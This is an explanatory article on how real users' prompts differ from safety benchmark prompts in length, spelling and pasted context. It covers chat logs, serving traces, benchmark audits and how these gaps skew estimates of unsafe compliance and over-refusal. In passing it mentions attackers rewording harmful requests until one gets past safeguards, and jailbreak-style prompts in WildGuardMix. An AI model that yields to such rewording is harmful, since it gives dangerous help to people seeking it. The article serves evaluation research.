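# Surface form of real user prompts and of safety test prompts: length, typos, pasted text, code and formatting

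## Surface form and its place in a safety estimate

The surface form of a prompt is how a person writes a request to an AI model: its length, spelling, register and layout, and any text around it. Before release, developers and outside researchers test models with their own prompts, which tend to be short, correctly spelled and free of context. Many users write quite differently. This difference matters for safety only if a model handles the same request properly in one form and badly in another.

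Requests can have the same intent, meaning what they ask for, but differ in surface form. A test author might write, "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix with bleach?" Somebody standing in a bathroom with a phone types "whcih cleaners cant u mix w bleach". A tenant who is moving out pastes the landlord's two-page cleaning checklist into the chat window and adds at the bottom, "also which cleaning products are dangerous to mix with bleach". All three people want the same list. The tenant's question has almost the same words as the test author's, but the two pages of unrelated text before it also change the surface form.

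A model might decline to answer, perhaps because "dangerous", "mix" and "bleach" together look like a request for a poison. This is a refusal, and the refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. Because the question is harmless, this refusal is also an over-refusal. If someone instead says they want to make toxic fumes to hurt a flatmate, the developer wants a refusal, and a response with usable instructions would be an unsafe compliance. The "attack success rate" that some papers report on plain requests is a measure of unsafe compliance. The harmful request can also arrive in all three forms.

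Changing a prompt's form can also change its intent. If the tenant had pasted threats against the flatmate instead of a checklist, the same last line would be a different request. An experimenter who adds context to a prompt therefore has to show that the context did not change the intent, which is harder than showing it for a typo.

A safety test prompt is written or selected to check whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers harmless ones. Test sets usually give each item one standard wording, called the canonical prompt. The bathroom message and the tenant's paste are examples of logged traffic, the record of what users sent to a model in use.

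### The public chat logs

AI companies hold the best logs and keep them private. Outsiders mostly work from three public collections.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. The conversations came from two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI software. One chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which accounted for about three quarters of the conversations, and the other ran on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data-collection agreement and then confirm in a pop-up that the transcript might be published.

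Those choices affected who took part, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The hosting site attracts people who work in IT. Users shared the link on Reddit, and anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to type things they would not type into a registered account. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT. All three contain messages from real users, yet the rate in WildChat is nearly forty times the rate in ShareGPT.

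*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot. Among the least active users of each service, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's most active users.

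An extended release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to August 2025, but much of the added material was probably not typed by people. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, estimate that it holds over 200,000 transcripts with the same opening line. Their best guess is that somebody was running an online agent on the free service. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a filter for often-repeated seven-word sequences cut the English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. Typo counts and message lengths measured on this release depend heavily on whether the analyst removed the repeats first.

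The second log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, spread over 25 models and about 210,000 internet addresses. They come from a website, run by the researchers, where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Visitors consented through the terms of use. Nearly half of the conversations went to one small open model, Vicuna-13B, because it was the site's default. The visitors were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, so some of these "real" prompts are tests. Zheng and colleagues warn that the log may include questions from two standard benchmarks, and that two of the twenty topic clusters they examined contained many prompts on a single template, possibly submitted by scripts. They left such repeats in on purpose. They tried to remove conversations containing personal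 information, which probably excluded pasted letters and CVs more often than bare questions.

ShareGPT was a browser extension that let people publish a ChatGPT conversation with one click. Contributors decided to share after they had seen the answers, so dull or embarrassing exchanges presumably stayed private, along with everything from people who never installed the extension. Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023), in *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, describe two releases of the data, one with about 52,000 conversations from before April 2023 and another with about 92,000 that runs to June. Studies of prompt quality nevertheless use ShareGPT, including *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which drew on it to count errors in user messages.

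Asking users for consent can also bias the data, because people who know researchers are watching may change how they behave (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Partly to avoid this, their *ShareChat* dataset uses 142,808 conversations from publicly shared links on five commercial chatbots. Donated histories also help avoid it, since donors typed most of their messages long before anyone asked for them. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported 202,590 conversations that reach into February 2026. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 donors supplied about 460 conversations each, while the average WildChat-4.8M user left fewer than two. Those donors needed at least 100 conversations to take part, so the sample excludes casual users.

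The three main logs are all out of date. Their prompts went to models from 2023 and early 2024 (mid-2025 in the extended WildChat), before people routinely gave models long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, put WildChat's uses two to three years behind current ones, but the failure rates they measured on it were, on average, within about a factor of three of the rates in OpenAI's own traffic.

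### Records of request size

Companies that run models for other businesses publish a different kind of record, which contains no text. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.48 billion requests from four months on a commercial marketplace for AI models, and gives each request's arrival time, model, and input and output token counts. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests from April 2025 to April 2026 and includes anonymous user identifiers. Companies usually leave out the text for privacy reasons. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), a study of a cluster at Alibaba's cloud service, uses token counts, timestamps and scrambled codes because company policy prohibited collecting raw inputs or outputs.

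These records avoid the worst problem of the chat logs, because nobody opted in. The year-long trace is recent and holds every request, not a sample. But typos, missing capitals and bulleted lists don't show up in a token count. The count also covers everything the model received, including earlier turns of a chat, so a five-word question at the end of a long exchange counts as a long input. Many of the senders are also programs, and Nixon and colleagues suspect that their highest-volume users include automated applications and agents. Over the year they also saw inputs grow longer and outputs shorter, so a measurement of how people write goes out of date even on a single platform.

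### The failure rate as a weighted average

Software engineers faced the problem of unrepresentative tests long before chatbots. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (a different Zhao from WildChat's), carries their standard answer over to language models. The probability of failure in use is a sum over all the inputs that users might send, with each input counted in proportion to how often they send it. Engineers call that distribution of inputs the operational profile. Sorting the inputs by surface form turns the sum into a short formula:

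r = Σ w_f × p_f

Here r is the failure rate after release, w_f is the share of traffic that arrives in form f, p_f is the failure rate within that form, and the shares add up to 1. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the inputs to multi-agent AI systems in the same way and estimates the shares from a usage log.

A safety estimate has to treat unsafe compliance and over-refusal as separate failures, because the first concerns harmful requests and the second harmless ones. These two groups of requests may well have different mixes of surface form. Most requests are harmless, so counts over a whole log mainly reflect the form of harmless requests.

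The figures in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic, and for simplicity both groups have the same mix of forms.

| Form | Share of traffic | Unsafe compliance (harmful requests) | Over-refusal (harmless requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and clean | 30% | 1% | 8% |
| Hurried, with typos | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| Under a pasted document | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| All traffic (r) | 100% | 2.5% | 5% |

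For unsafe compliance, the sum is 0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2.5%. A test set of short, clean prompts would give 1%, so for 10,000 harmful requests the developer would expect 100 unsafe answers and get 250. For over-refusal, the same test set would give 8%, while the rate in real use is 5%. A clean test set can therefore make a model look both safer and more prone to over-refusal than it is.

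The gap between the true rate and the clean-prompt rate is itself a weighted sum:

r − p_clean = Σ w_f × (p_f − p_clean)

Each form adds to the gap its share of traffic times the difference between its failure rate and the clean one. In the invented case, typos add 0.5 × 1, or half a percentage point, and pasted documents add 0.2 × 5, or a full point, even though typos are more common. If every form has the same failure rate, the gap is zero. A test set of only tidy one-line questions would then give the right estimate even if such questions were rare in real traffic. Showing that clean test prompts mislead therefore takes experiments as well as descriptions of user prompts.

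Under the formula, an odd form that almost nobody uses adds very little to r, even if the model fails badly on it, so it can safely be ignored. The same holds for rare software faults. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each surface about once in 5,000 years of running, on average. Fixing a hundred such faults improves reliability less than fixing one that surfaces every five years.

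Adding a few messy prompts to a test set does not by itself correct the estimate. Testing equal numbers of prompts in each of the three forms would give an average of 3% (from 1%, 2% and 6%), which is too high. But a tester who knows each form's share of traffic can test the forms in any proportion and reweight the results, a correction that Zhao describes for tests that deliberately oversample likely failures. Reweighting cannot help with a form that the test set leaves out. Testers can also draw prompts at random from real traffic, as OpenAI did for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), so that each form's share of the sample is close to its share of traffic.

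Two services that run the same model can have different failure rates because their users send different mixes of prompts, so a single published rate for the model applies only to one mix. On the invented figures, an office tool would have an unsafe compliance rate of 4.3% if 10% of its prompts were clean, 30% had typos and 60% were placed under pasted documents.

The average also describes only people who write as they normally would. Someone determined to get a harmful answer can reword the request until one version works, so the highest p_f matters rather than the mean. Zhao therefore separates reliability from security and says that claims about attackers need their own analysis.

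There is some reason to expect p_f to vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used Grok-3 to produce 25 rewrites of harmful queries, and the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. But a rewrite can change tone, detail and framing at once, so the result doesn't show how much effect spelling, length or a pasted document has alone.

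The error in a safety estimate from a clean test set therefore depends on how much the mix of forms in real traffic differs from the mix in safety tests, and on whether the failure rate changes when only the form of a request changes. Logs and size records can show the difference in mix, but they are a poor guide to the effect of form on failures, because people who write differently also tend to ask for different things.

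## Length and phrasing of logged prompts and safety test prompts

Published figures for typical prompt length range from under twenty tokens to several thousand. Some of this variation comes from differences between users, but much of it comes from studies counting different things.

Some studies measure the length of a single message, which is everything a person types or pastes and sends at once. Others add up all of one user's messages in a conversation. Companies that run models usually count the whole request, which is everything the model reads before its next reply: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the app), the earlier messages and replies, any files, and the new message.

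Suppose the tenant who pasted the landlord's checklist follows up with "ok and which one is worst for asthma". The new message is eight words long, but the tenant's text in the whole conversation, including the checklist, is more than two pages long. The full request is longer still because it also includes the system prompt and the model's first answer.

Each request to WildChat's service carried the whole conversation so far. The average user message was 296 tokens long and the average reply 441. At those lengths, the third request in a conversation holds three messages and two replies, or about 1,770 tokens, of which only the last 296 are new. Zhao and colleagues found that about 41% of conversations went past the first turn and 3.7% past the tenth.

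### Message lengths in the chat logs

Zhao and colleagues report a mean of 295.58 user tokens for WildChat (standard deviation 1,609.18) and 69.83 for LMSYS-Chat-1M (standard deviation 143.49). They do not state in the table whether these figures are per message or per conversation. Zheng and colleagues, who built LMSYS-Chat-1M, used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and counted 69.5 tokens per prompt in conversations that average two turns, so the table's figures are per message. The user's text in a whole conversation therefore averages roughly 140 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 750 in WildChat.

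Zheng, Fu and colleagues (October 2026) measured the prompt lengths in LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT again in *Denoising Surface*, a study of how to schedule work on AI servers. They also give the median, the length that half of the prompts exceed. (This Zheng is not the one who worked on LMSYS-Chat-1M.) Both counts include Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions that a language model wrote, which is a useful contrast with the logs.

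| Collection | Turns per conversation | Mean tokens per message (standard deviation), Zhao and colleagues | Mean and median tokens, Zheng, Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 2.54 | 295.58 (1,609.18) | not counted |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.02 | 69.83 (143.49) | 99.8 and 42 |
| ShareGPT | 3.51 | 94.46 (626.39) | 207.7 and 42 |
| Alpaca | 1.00 | 19.67 (15.19) | 37.4 and 33 |

In all three logs the standard deviation is at least twice the mean. Since no message can be shorter than one token, a spread that wide must come from a heavy tail, meaning a small number of very long messages. For example, 99 messages of 40 tokens each and one pasted report of 6,000 tokens have a median of 40 and a mean of 99.6, almost exactly the recount's figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M. The report contains 60% of all the tokens. ShareGPT has the same median as LMSYS-Chat-1M but twice the mean, so its long messages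 are much longer or more common. In Alpaca, where nobody pasted anything, the mean and the median are nearly equal.

The recount is about 18 tokens higher even for Alpaca, where the number of turns cannot be the reason because every item is a single instruction. The recount may have included the marker tokens that chat models need around each message, which would add a fixed amount to every prompt. Some Alpaca instructions also come with a separate input text, which one count may have included and the other left out. If marker tokens are the explanation, the typical LMSYS-Chat-1M message has about 24 tokens, not 42, and the markers would also explain more than half of the 30-token gap between the two means for that log.

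They cannot explain the 113-token gap for ShareGPT. The two studies probably used different data: Zhao and colleagues counted 94,145 conversations, while the recount cites the release named for its 52,000. A few hundred long pastes can change the mean of a heavy-tailed log a great deal while barely changing the median, so we shouldn't expect means from different releases to agree. Counting only opening messages would probably also give a higher mean than counting all messages, because people tend to paste a document first and then ask short follow-up questions.

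Even in the same table, WildChat's mean prompt length is four times that of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The tokenizer may explain part of the gap. Russian and Chinese make up about 25% of WildChat's turns and 5% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Llama 2 tokenizer that Zhao and colleagues used splits both languages into many more tokens than English. The models matter too. Vicuna-13B, which handled nearly half of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, was trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so pasting a long report into it was of little use. About 17% of WildChat's conversations went to versions of GPT-4 that accept far longer inputs.

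Very long messages are rare in all of the public logs. Zheng, Fu and colleagues wanted to test prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, but found so few in real data that they generated their own from random tokens. Some analyses also exclude the longest messages. Before grouping messages by topic, Zheng and colleagues discarded any shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, so their topic results leave out very short messages and long pasted documents.

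### Request sizes

Prompts are much longer on services that pass requests to models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers about two years of traffic on OpenRouter, which connects apps and developers to several hundred models. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, while the average reply grew from about 150 to 400. These figures are approximate, and they don't quite fit the study's combined average of a little over 5,400 tokens for prompt and reply in late 2025.

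The study, by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, used token counts and other metadata but not the text of any prompt. The platform's traffic seems less representative of how people use language models than the study claims, since it excludes chats in companies' own apps. Nearly all of the growth in prompt size came from programming, while the other categories stayed fairly flat. The fourfold rise is therefore poor evidence that people who ask a chatbot about cleaning products now write longer questions.

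The year-long trace of Nixon and colleagues comes from Chutes, a platform that runs both well-known open models and models that users upload. Its 6.12 billion requests contained 35.8 trillion input tokens, an average of about 5,850 per request, while replies averaged about 410 tokens. Most inputs fell between roughly 100 and 100,000 tokens, and the median stayed in the thousands every month. The increase in input length over the year appears mainly when users are grouped by the date they joined, with later joiners typically sending longer inputs.

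In a chat log, most prompts are short and a few are very long, but on Chutes the typical request is long. The volume and timing of the requests suggest that programs send much of this traffic. The trace has 314,970 users, who averaged more than 19,000 requests each over the year, or about 53 a day, though most sent relatively few. When the same user returned to the same model, roughly half of the requests arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one, too soon for a person to have read a reply and typed the next message.

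Repeated text also accounts for much of the length. During the last two months of the trace, Chutes recorded how many input tokens its servers had already processed for an earlier request. Most requests reused either almost nothing or nearly the whole input. When a request reuses nearly everything, the new text at the end is short, even if the total is 10,000 tokens. The count cannot show whether a person or a program wrote the new text.

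Counting messages instead of requests changes the weights in a failure-rate estimate. In the invented log of 99 short messages and one pasted report, long messages have a weight of 1%, so a failure rate ten percentage points higher on long messages would raise the overall rate by only 0.1 points. On Chutes, requests of a thousand tokens or more have a weight of over 50%, so the same weakness would raise the overall rate by more than five points. Requests are the better basis for the estimate because the model's answer depends on everything it reads.

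### Length of safety test prompts

Safety tests usually send each prompt alone, apart from any system prompt. *AdvBench*, one of the most widely used sets, contains 520 harmful requests, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sent each request verbatim as a single user message. In such tests, the user's whole message is a request of a few words.

The best length figures are for *HarmBench*, another common set of harmful requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its 400 items have a mean length of 17.86 tokens and a median of 17, with a range of 6 to 39. Some HarmBench items come with a passage that the request refers to. The count must exclude these passages, since they would not fit in 39 tokens, so those items are longer in use than the figures suggest. They are also an exception to the rule that test prompts contain only the request.

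Studies report the length of other sets in characters or words, or not at all. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) compared five sets and found two groups. Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate (the benchmark of the industry body MLCommons) had median lengths between 55 and 136 characters, or roughly 10 to 25 words. GretelAI and WildGuardMix had medians of over 700 characters. The paper suggests that the longer prompts test more nuanced, realistic situations. That is doubtful for WildGuardMix, because it mixes plain requests with prompts engineered to get past safeguards, which tend to be long for other reasons.

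*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, has the most detailed length statistics. The mean is 6.0 words, the median 6 and the maximum 16. In characters, the mean is 42.8, the median 42 and the maximum 103. Kazakh often expresses in one word what takes several in English, so a six-word Kazakh prompt would be somewhat longer in English. The paper describes its prompts as similar to typical user queries. They may well resemble short queries, but they are too short to include pasted paragraphs.

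| Test set | Items | Length |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | mean 17.86 tokens, median 17, maximum 39, without attached passages |
| KZ-SafetyPrompts | 5,717 | mean 6.0 words, median 6, maximum 16 |
| Aegis, BeaverTails, AILuminate | varies | medians of 55 to 136 characters |
| GretelAI, WildGuardMix | varies | medians over 700 characters |
| SSP-Bench, harmful requests | 1,768 | target of one to three sentences, under 500 characters |
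| SSP-Bench, harmless questions | 684 | target of mostly 8 to 15 words |
| AdvBench | 520 | not usually reported; single-sentence instructions |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | not usually reported; direct requests, mostly a sentence or two |
| XSTest | 450 | not usually reported; short questions |

Papers that use AdvBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest tend to give the number of prompts but not their length. *RealSafe-R1* (2025), for example, describes StrongREJECT as 313 malicious prompts on subjects such as violence, deception and hate, and XSTest as 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts are meant to catch over-refusal. One question of this kind is which battles of the First World War were the deadliest.

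The table lists targets for SSP-Bench because a model writes new prompts for each run. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) prints the instructions given to the model. Harmful requests must be one to three sentences of under 500 characters, with direct phrasing and no role-play. The stated reason is that "Real users type concise requests, not essays." Harmless questions should have a casual tone and vary in length, mostly from 8 to 15 words.

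The logs support that reason for typical messages but contradict it for the longest ones. The median LMSYS-Chat-1M message is 42 tokens in the recount, or perhaps 24 if marker tokens inflate the figure, compared with 17 for HarmBench. The studies used different tokenizers, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is modest. The logs differ more from HarmBench in their long messages, which pull the mean well above the median. The mean is 2.4 times the median for LMSYS-Chat-1M and nearly five times for ShareGPT, but only 5% above it for HarmBench. A limit of 500 characters, roughly 125 tokens, excludes nearly all the messages that raise the logs' means.

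People who write prompts for a dataset also seem to write shorter ones than people who want something from a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues counted an average of 18.9 tokens per prompt in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which came from 143 contributors, and 36.9 in OpenAssistant, which was written by volunteers. Dolly's expert-written prompts are an exception. They average 110 tokens in Zhao and colleagues' count, partly because many include a passage to summarise or answer questions about.

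The log counts come mostly from harmless messages, so they are a reasonable guide to the lengths an over-refusal test should cover, but a weaker guide for harmful requests.

### How test prompts come to sound alike

Few safety test sets contain prompts that users typed to get something done. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. About half (70) were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them, and another 26 used templates. Language models wrote 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023 entirely. Very few datasets came from people using a model naturally, and those came mostly from paid crowdworkers or entrants in online competitions.

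Templates make large test sets out of very few sentences. HolisticBias, a test for social bias, combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to get some 459,800 test cases. The size allows a careful comparison between descriptions, which is the purpose of the set. But because every case uses one of the same 26 patterns, the set gives almost no information about how a model handles other ways of writing.

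Most entries in AdvBench are commands that open with a verb such as "write", "create" or "develop", and they have the spelling and punctuation of edited text. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the set, the researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions themselves, then showed five at a time, chosen at random, to a version of Vicuna without safety training and asked it for ten more. A language model given such a request tends to copy the examples' grammar as well as their subject, so a pattern can spread without any formal template.

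Newer models do not necessarily write more varied prompts. Röttger and colleagues note that 200 harmful questions GPT-3.5 wrote for one study resemble a set that people wrote by hand. The instructions for SSP-Bench's harmless questions call for short questions in the casual style of real users. Their example answer, "How did Atlanta newspapers fuel the 1906 massacre?", is short, but it is a complete sentence with correct capitals and a question mark.

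Safety test prompts use explicit harm words because each prompt needs a correct answer, either to refuse or to help, and a bare sentence has no surrounding text to settle which. HarmBench used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of large AI companies into guidelines, wrote the requests by hand, and dropped any that could plausibly have an innocent purpose. The labels of the remaining requests are hard to dispute, but the test omits ambiguous questions asked with bad intentions.

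Harmless test questions contain alarming words to check whether a model overreacts to them. SSP-Bench tells its generator to use sensitive terms and to aim for questions that models would refuse 70% to 90% of the time. When selecting items, it gives the most weight to those on which models disagree, because an item that every model answers the same way cannot help rank them. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a 20% refusal rate on such questions does not estimate the rate on ordinary harmless traffic, where few messages are so borderline.

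Later test sets often reuse the canonical prompts of earlier ones. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their items from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 from 2023. One of these, QHarm, comes entirely from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Model developers use only a small fraction of the available sets when they report results, so the phrasing of a few popular ones has a large effect. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counts more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of the main sets related to them.

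SSP-Bench is an attempt to avoid this problem. In three runs on cultural satire, its generator produced a request for a stand-up routine, a question about a meme and a request for a mock headline. This gives a tester several prompts on the same subject, but they differ in what they ask for as well as in wording.

### Audits of AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter combined the two sets and extracted the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. Many were openly incriminating. The phrases include "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions", and several others name a crime. Some words, such as "without", "getting" and "caught", are incriminating only in combination. The analysis does not measure what share of the items contains at least one of these phrases.

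They also measured repetition by comparing every item with every other item in the same set, counting an item as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other passed a threshold. As a baseline, they used equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In AdvBench, more than 11% of items were duplicated at a similarity threshold of 0.99, and more than 45% at 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the GSM8K sample. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its items duplicated at 0.85, but that was still more than four times the 3.5% in its baseline.

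Some of the gap between AdvBench and the mathematics baseline reflects subject matter, since mathematics problems can be about trains, apples or wages, while requests for harmful help draw on a smaller vocabulary. But AdvBench has dozens of pairs of items with a similarity of 0.99, which is hard to explain by a shared subject.

Duplication also makes test results look more precise than they are. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of AdvBench. If the 520 items were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points. If they were equivalent to only 100 independent items, a number chosen for illustration, it would be 3.8 points. A model that has learned to refuse one common phrase can also pass many items because they contain that phrase, so the score may reflect its reaction to the phrase more than to the intent.

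A second audit, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It measured similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and by meaning, using a small neural network. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the word measure and 0.19 on the neural measure. Their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055, so they were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

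By a separate distance measure, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Testing with both sets therefore doesn't resemble ordinary traffic much more closely than testing with one.

Neither kind of similarity separates a prompt's form from its intent. Harmful requests share words like "steal" and "hack" because of what they ask for, so they would differ from a sample of mostly harmless queries even if they matched the style of real users perfectly. A fairer test of phrasing would compare the benchmarks with the harmful messages in the log. The paper limits its conclusion to ordinary traffic and notes that a benchmark could be unlike everyday use but still close to what people with bad intentions send.

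Golchin and Wetter argue that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely use the incriminating language found in benchmarks such as AdvBench, because it would trigger a model's safeguards. This is plausible for someone who has already run into a refusal and is trying to get around it. It is less obvious for someone who is angry or has never tried before and types the request as it comes to mind. Golchin and Wetter's word counts cover only the benchmarks, so they don't show how often either kind of person writes like AdvBench.

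Determining whether real harmful requests are worded like benchmark prompts would take a large collection of them, and according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, no public one is known. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a partial substitute, with 54,427 conversations flagged by OpenAI's moderation classifier. But 33,968 of those were flagged for sexual content, whereas the most frequent phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench concern hacking, theft and fraud. Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful conversations that the classifier had missed. If the classifier catches blunt wording more easily than indirect wording, the flagged requests would resemble benchmark prompts more closely than the log's harmful requests do overall.

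## Spelling mistakes and informal wording

An experimenter can misspell a harmful request or make its wording more casual, then compare the model's responses to the original and the altered version. The logs show roughly how many users write this way.

### How many prompts contain errors

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 check 500 user inputs from ShareGPT for typing errors, grammatical mistakes, and content unrelated to the main question. More than 40% of the inputs contained at least one of the three. Later papers cite this figure as the share of prompts with typos or grammar mistakes, but it is only an upper limit, because it also includes correctly written inputs with unrelated content. ShareGPT's contributors may also have preferred to publish tidy conversations.

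Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *PromptSet*, estimate that about one in eight of the prompts that developers write into their programs contains a typo. They collected 61,448 different prompts from open-source Python code and ran a spellchecker on the English ones. The spellchecker reported close to 28,000 errors, many of them names or programming terms. They removed capitalised words and words with underscores, which left 16,989. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that only 33% to 40% were real mistakes, which implies roughly 5,600 to 6,800 typos in about 49,000 English prompts.

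Dividing one by the other gives between 11% and 14%, but only if no prompt contains more than one typo. The estimate could be too high if some do, but it could also be too low, because the filter discarded real typos in capitalised words and a spellchecker misses errors that form another word, such as "form" for "from". A program also repeats its author's typo in every request it sends, so one developer's misspelling can appear in thousands of requests.

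*Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, by Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), offers the best comparison between people and language models. They selected about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which somebody worked on one task for at least four turns. They then had a language model play the user and work on the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Some simulated users had only the generic role of "a human user", while others had a detailed, task-specific role, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. A rule-based grammar checker counted possible errors in the real and simulated messages.

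| Who wrote the user's messages | Turns | Words per conversation | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 9.17 |
| Gemma 3, generic role | 4.3 | 309 | 2.00 |
| Gemma 3, detailed role | 5.2 | 412 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic role | 7.0 | 418 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed role | 6.3 | 524 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.2, generic role | 5.0 | 659 | 9.91 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed role | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.52 |
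| UserLM, a model trained on WildChat to write as users do | 7.4 | 90 | 10.77 |

Real users wrote about 21 words per message, while GPT-5.2 in a detailed role wrote about 300. The Gemma and GPT-4o-mini simulators had error scores less than a third as high as real users'.

GPT-5.2 in the generic role is the exception, scoring slightly higher than the real users, but the table doesn't give a unit for the score. If the score is the number of errors per conversation, real users made about six errors per 100 words and GPT-5.2 made 1.5, so GPT-5.2 is not an exception. If the score is a rate, GPT-5.2 produced slightly more flagged errors per 100 words than people did. These might not be spelling mistakes, since a rule-based checker can also flag names, code and unusual punctuation.

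Most chat models write polished prose unless told otherwise, probably because developers train them on edited text and then reward them for answers people like. The comparison suggests that asking a model to play a human user does little to change this. A model that drafts harmful requests for a test set will probably also spell them correctly. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, encouraged their models to imitate writers of different ages and language proficiency for variety. Human experts then edited each prompt in two or three rounds. One finished prompt gives a loan applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio in complete, correctly punctuated sentences.

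Models differ in how much they write like people, but newer or larger models do not reliably do so more. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put people and AI agents in the same chat rooms. The people made about twice as many spelling errors as the agents overall, but one model, Qwen2.5-14B, came close to the human rate.

Telling a model to make mistakes creates a different problem, because someone has to choose how many. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* instructs one of its simulated users to put typing errors into roughly one word in five. By the grammar checker's count, which includes grammar mistakes, real users make an error in about one word in 11 or one in 16, depending on the unit. A test built on the one-in-five instruction would contain many more errors than the average conversation in the logs.

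### How a misspelling changes the model's input

The tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, made up largely of letter sequences common in ordinary writing. A frequent word such as "which" is usually a single token. The misspelling "whcih" in the earlier bathroom message, "whcih cleaners cant u mix w bleach", is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer might split it into "wh", "c" and "ih".

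The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding for "which" reflects what the model learned from seeing that word in training, but the embeddings for "c" and "ih" carry very little information about what the writer meant. In later layers, a mechanism called attention mixes information between positions, so the model can often work out the intended word from the fragments and the words around them. But Lacalamita (2026) points out in *PARSE* that if the tokenizer splits two prompts with the same meaning differently, they are different inputs from the first layer onward, and the responses can differ too.

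The effect of a typo also depends on which word is misspelled. "Whcih" is nearly harmless because the rest of the sentence makes the question clear. "Bleech" could matter more, because a model trained to be careful about mixing chemicals presumably relies on words like "bleach" to identify the subject.

Some evidence fits this account. Wang and colleagues added errors to 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and measured the accuracy of three models. Errors from scanned text, which break words into odd character sequences, lowered accuracy more than a similar rate of speech-recognition errors, which mostly leave whole words. Typing errors also lowered it substantially, and grammatical mistakes lowered it least. Across all the types of disruption tested, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 2.5% to 8.2%. Lacalamita likewise found that grammatical rewrites barely changed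 the output of three models, whereas typos and dialect changed it significantly. Neither study changed the tokenizer while keeping the errors fixed, so the results also fit another explanation from Wang and colleagues, that models have seen more bad grammar than scanning errors in training.

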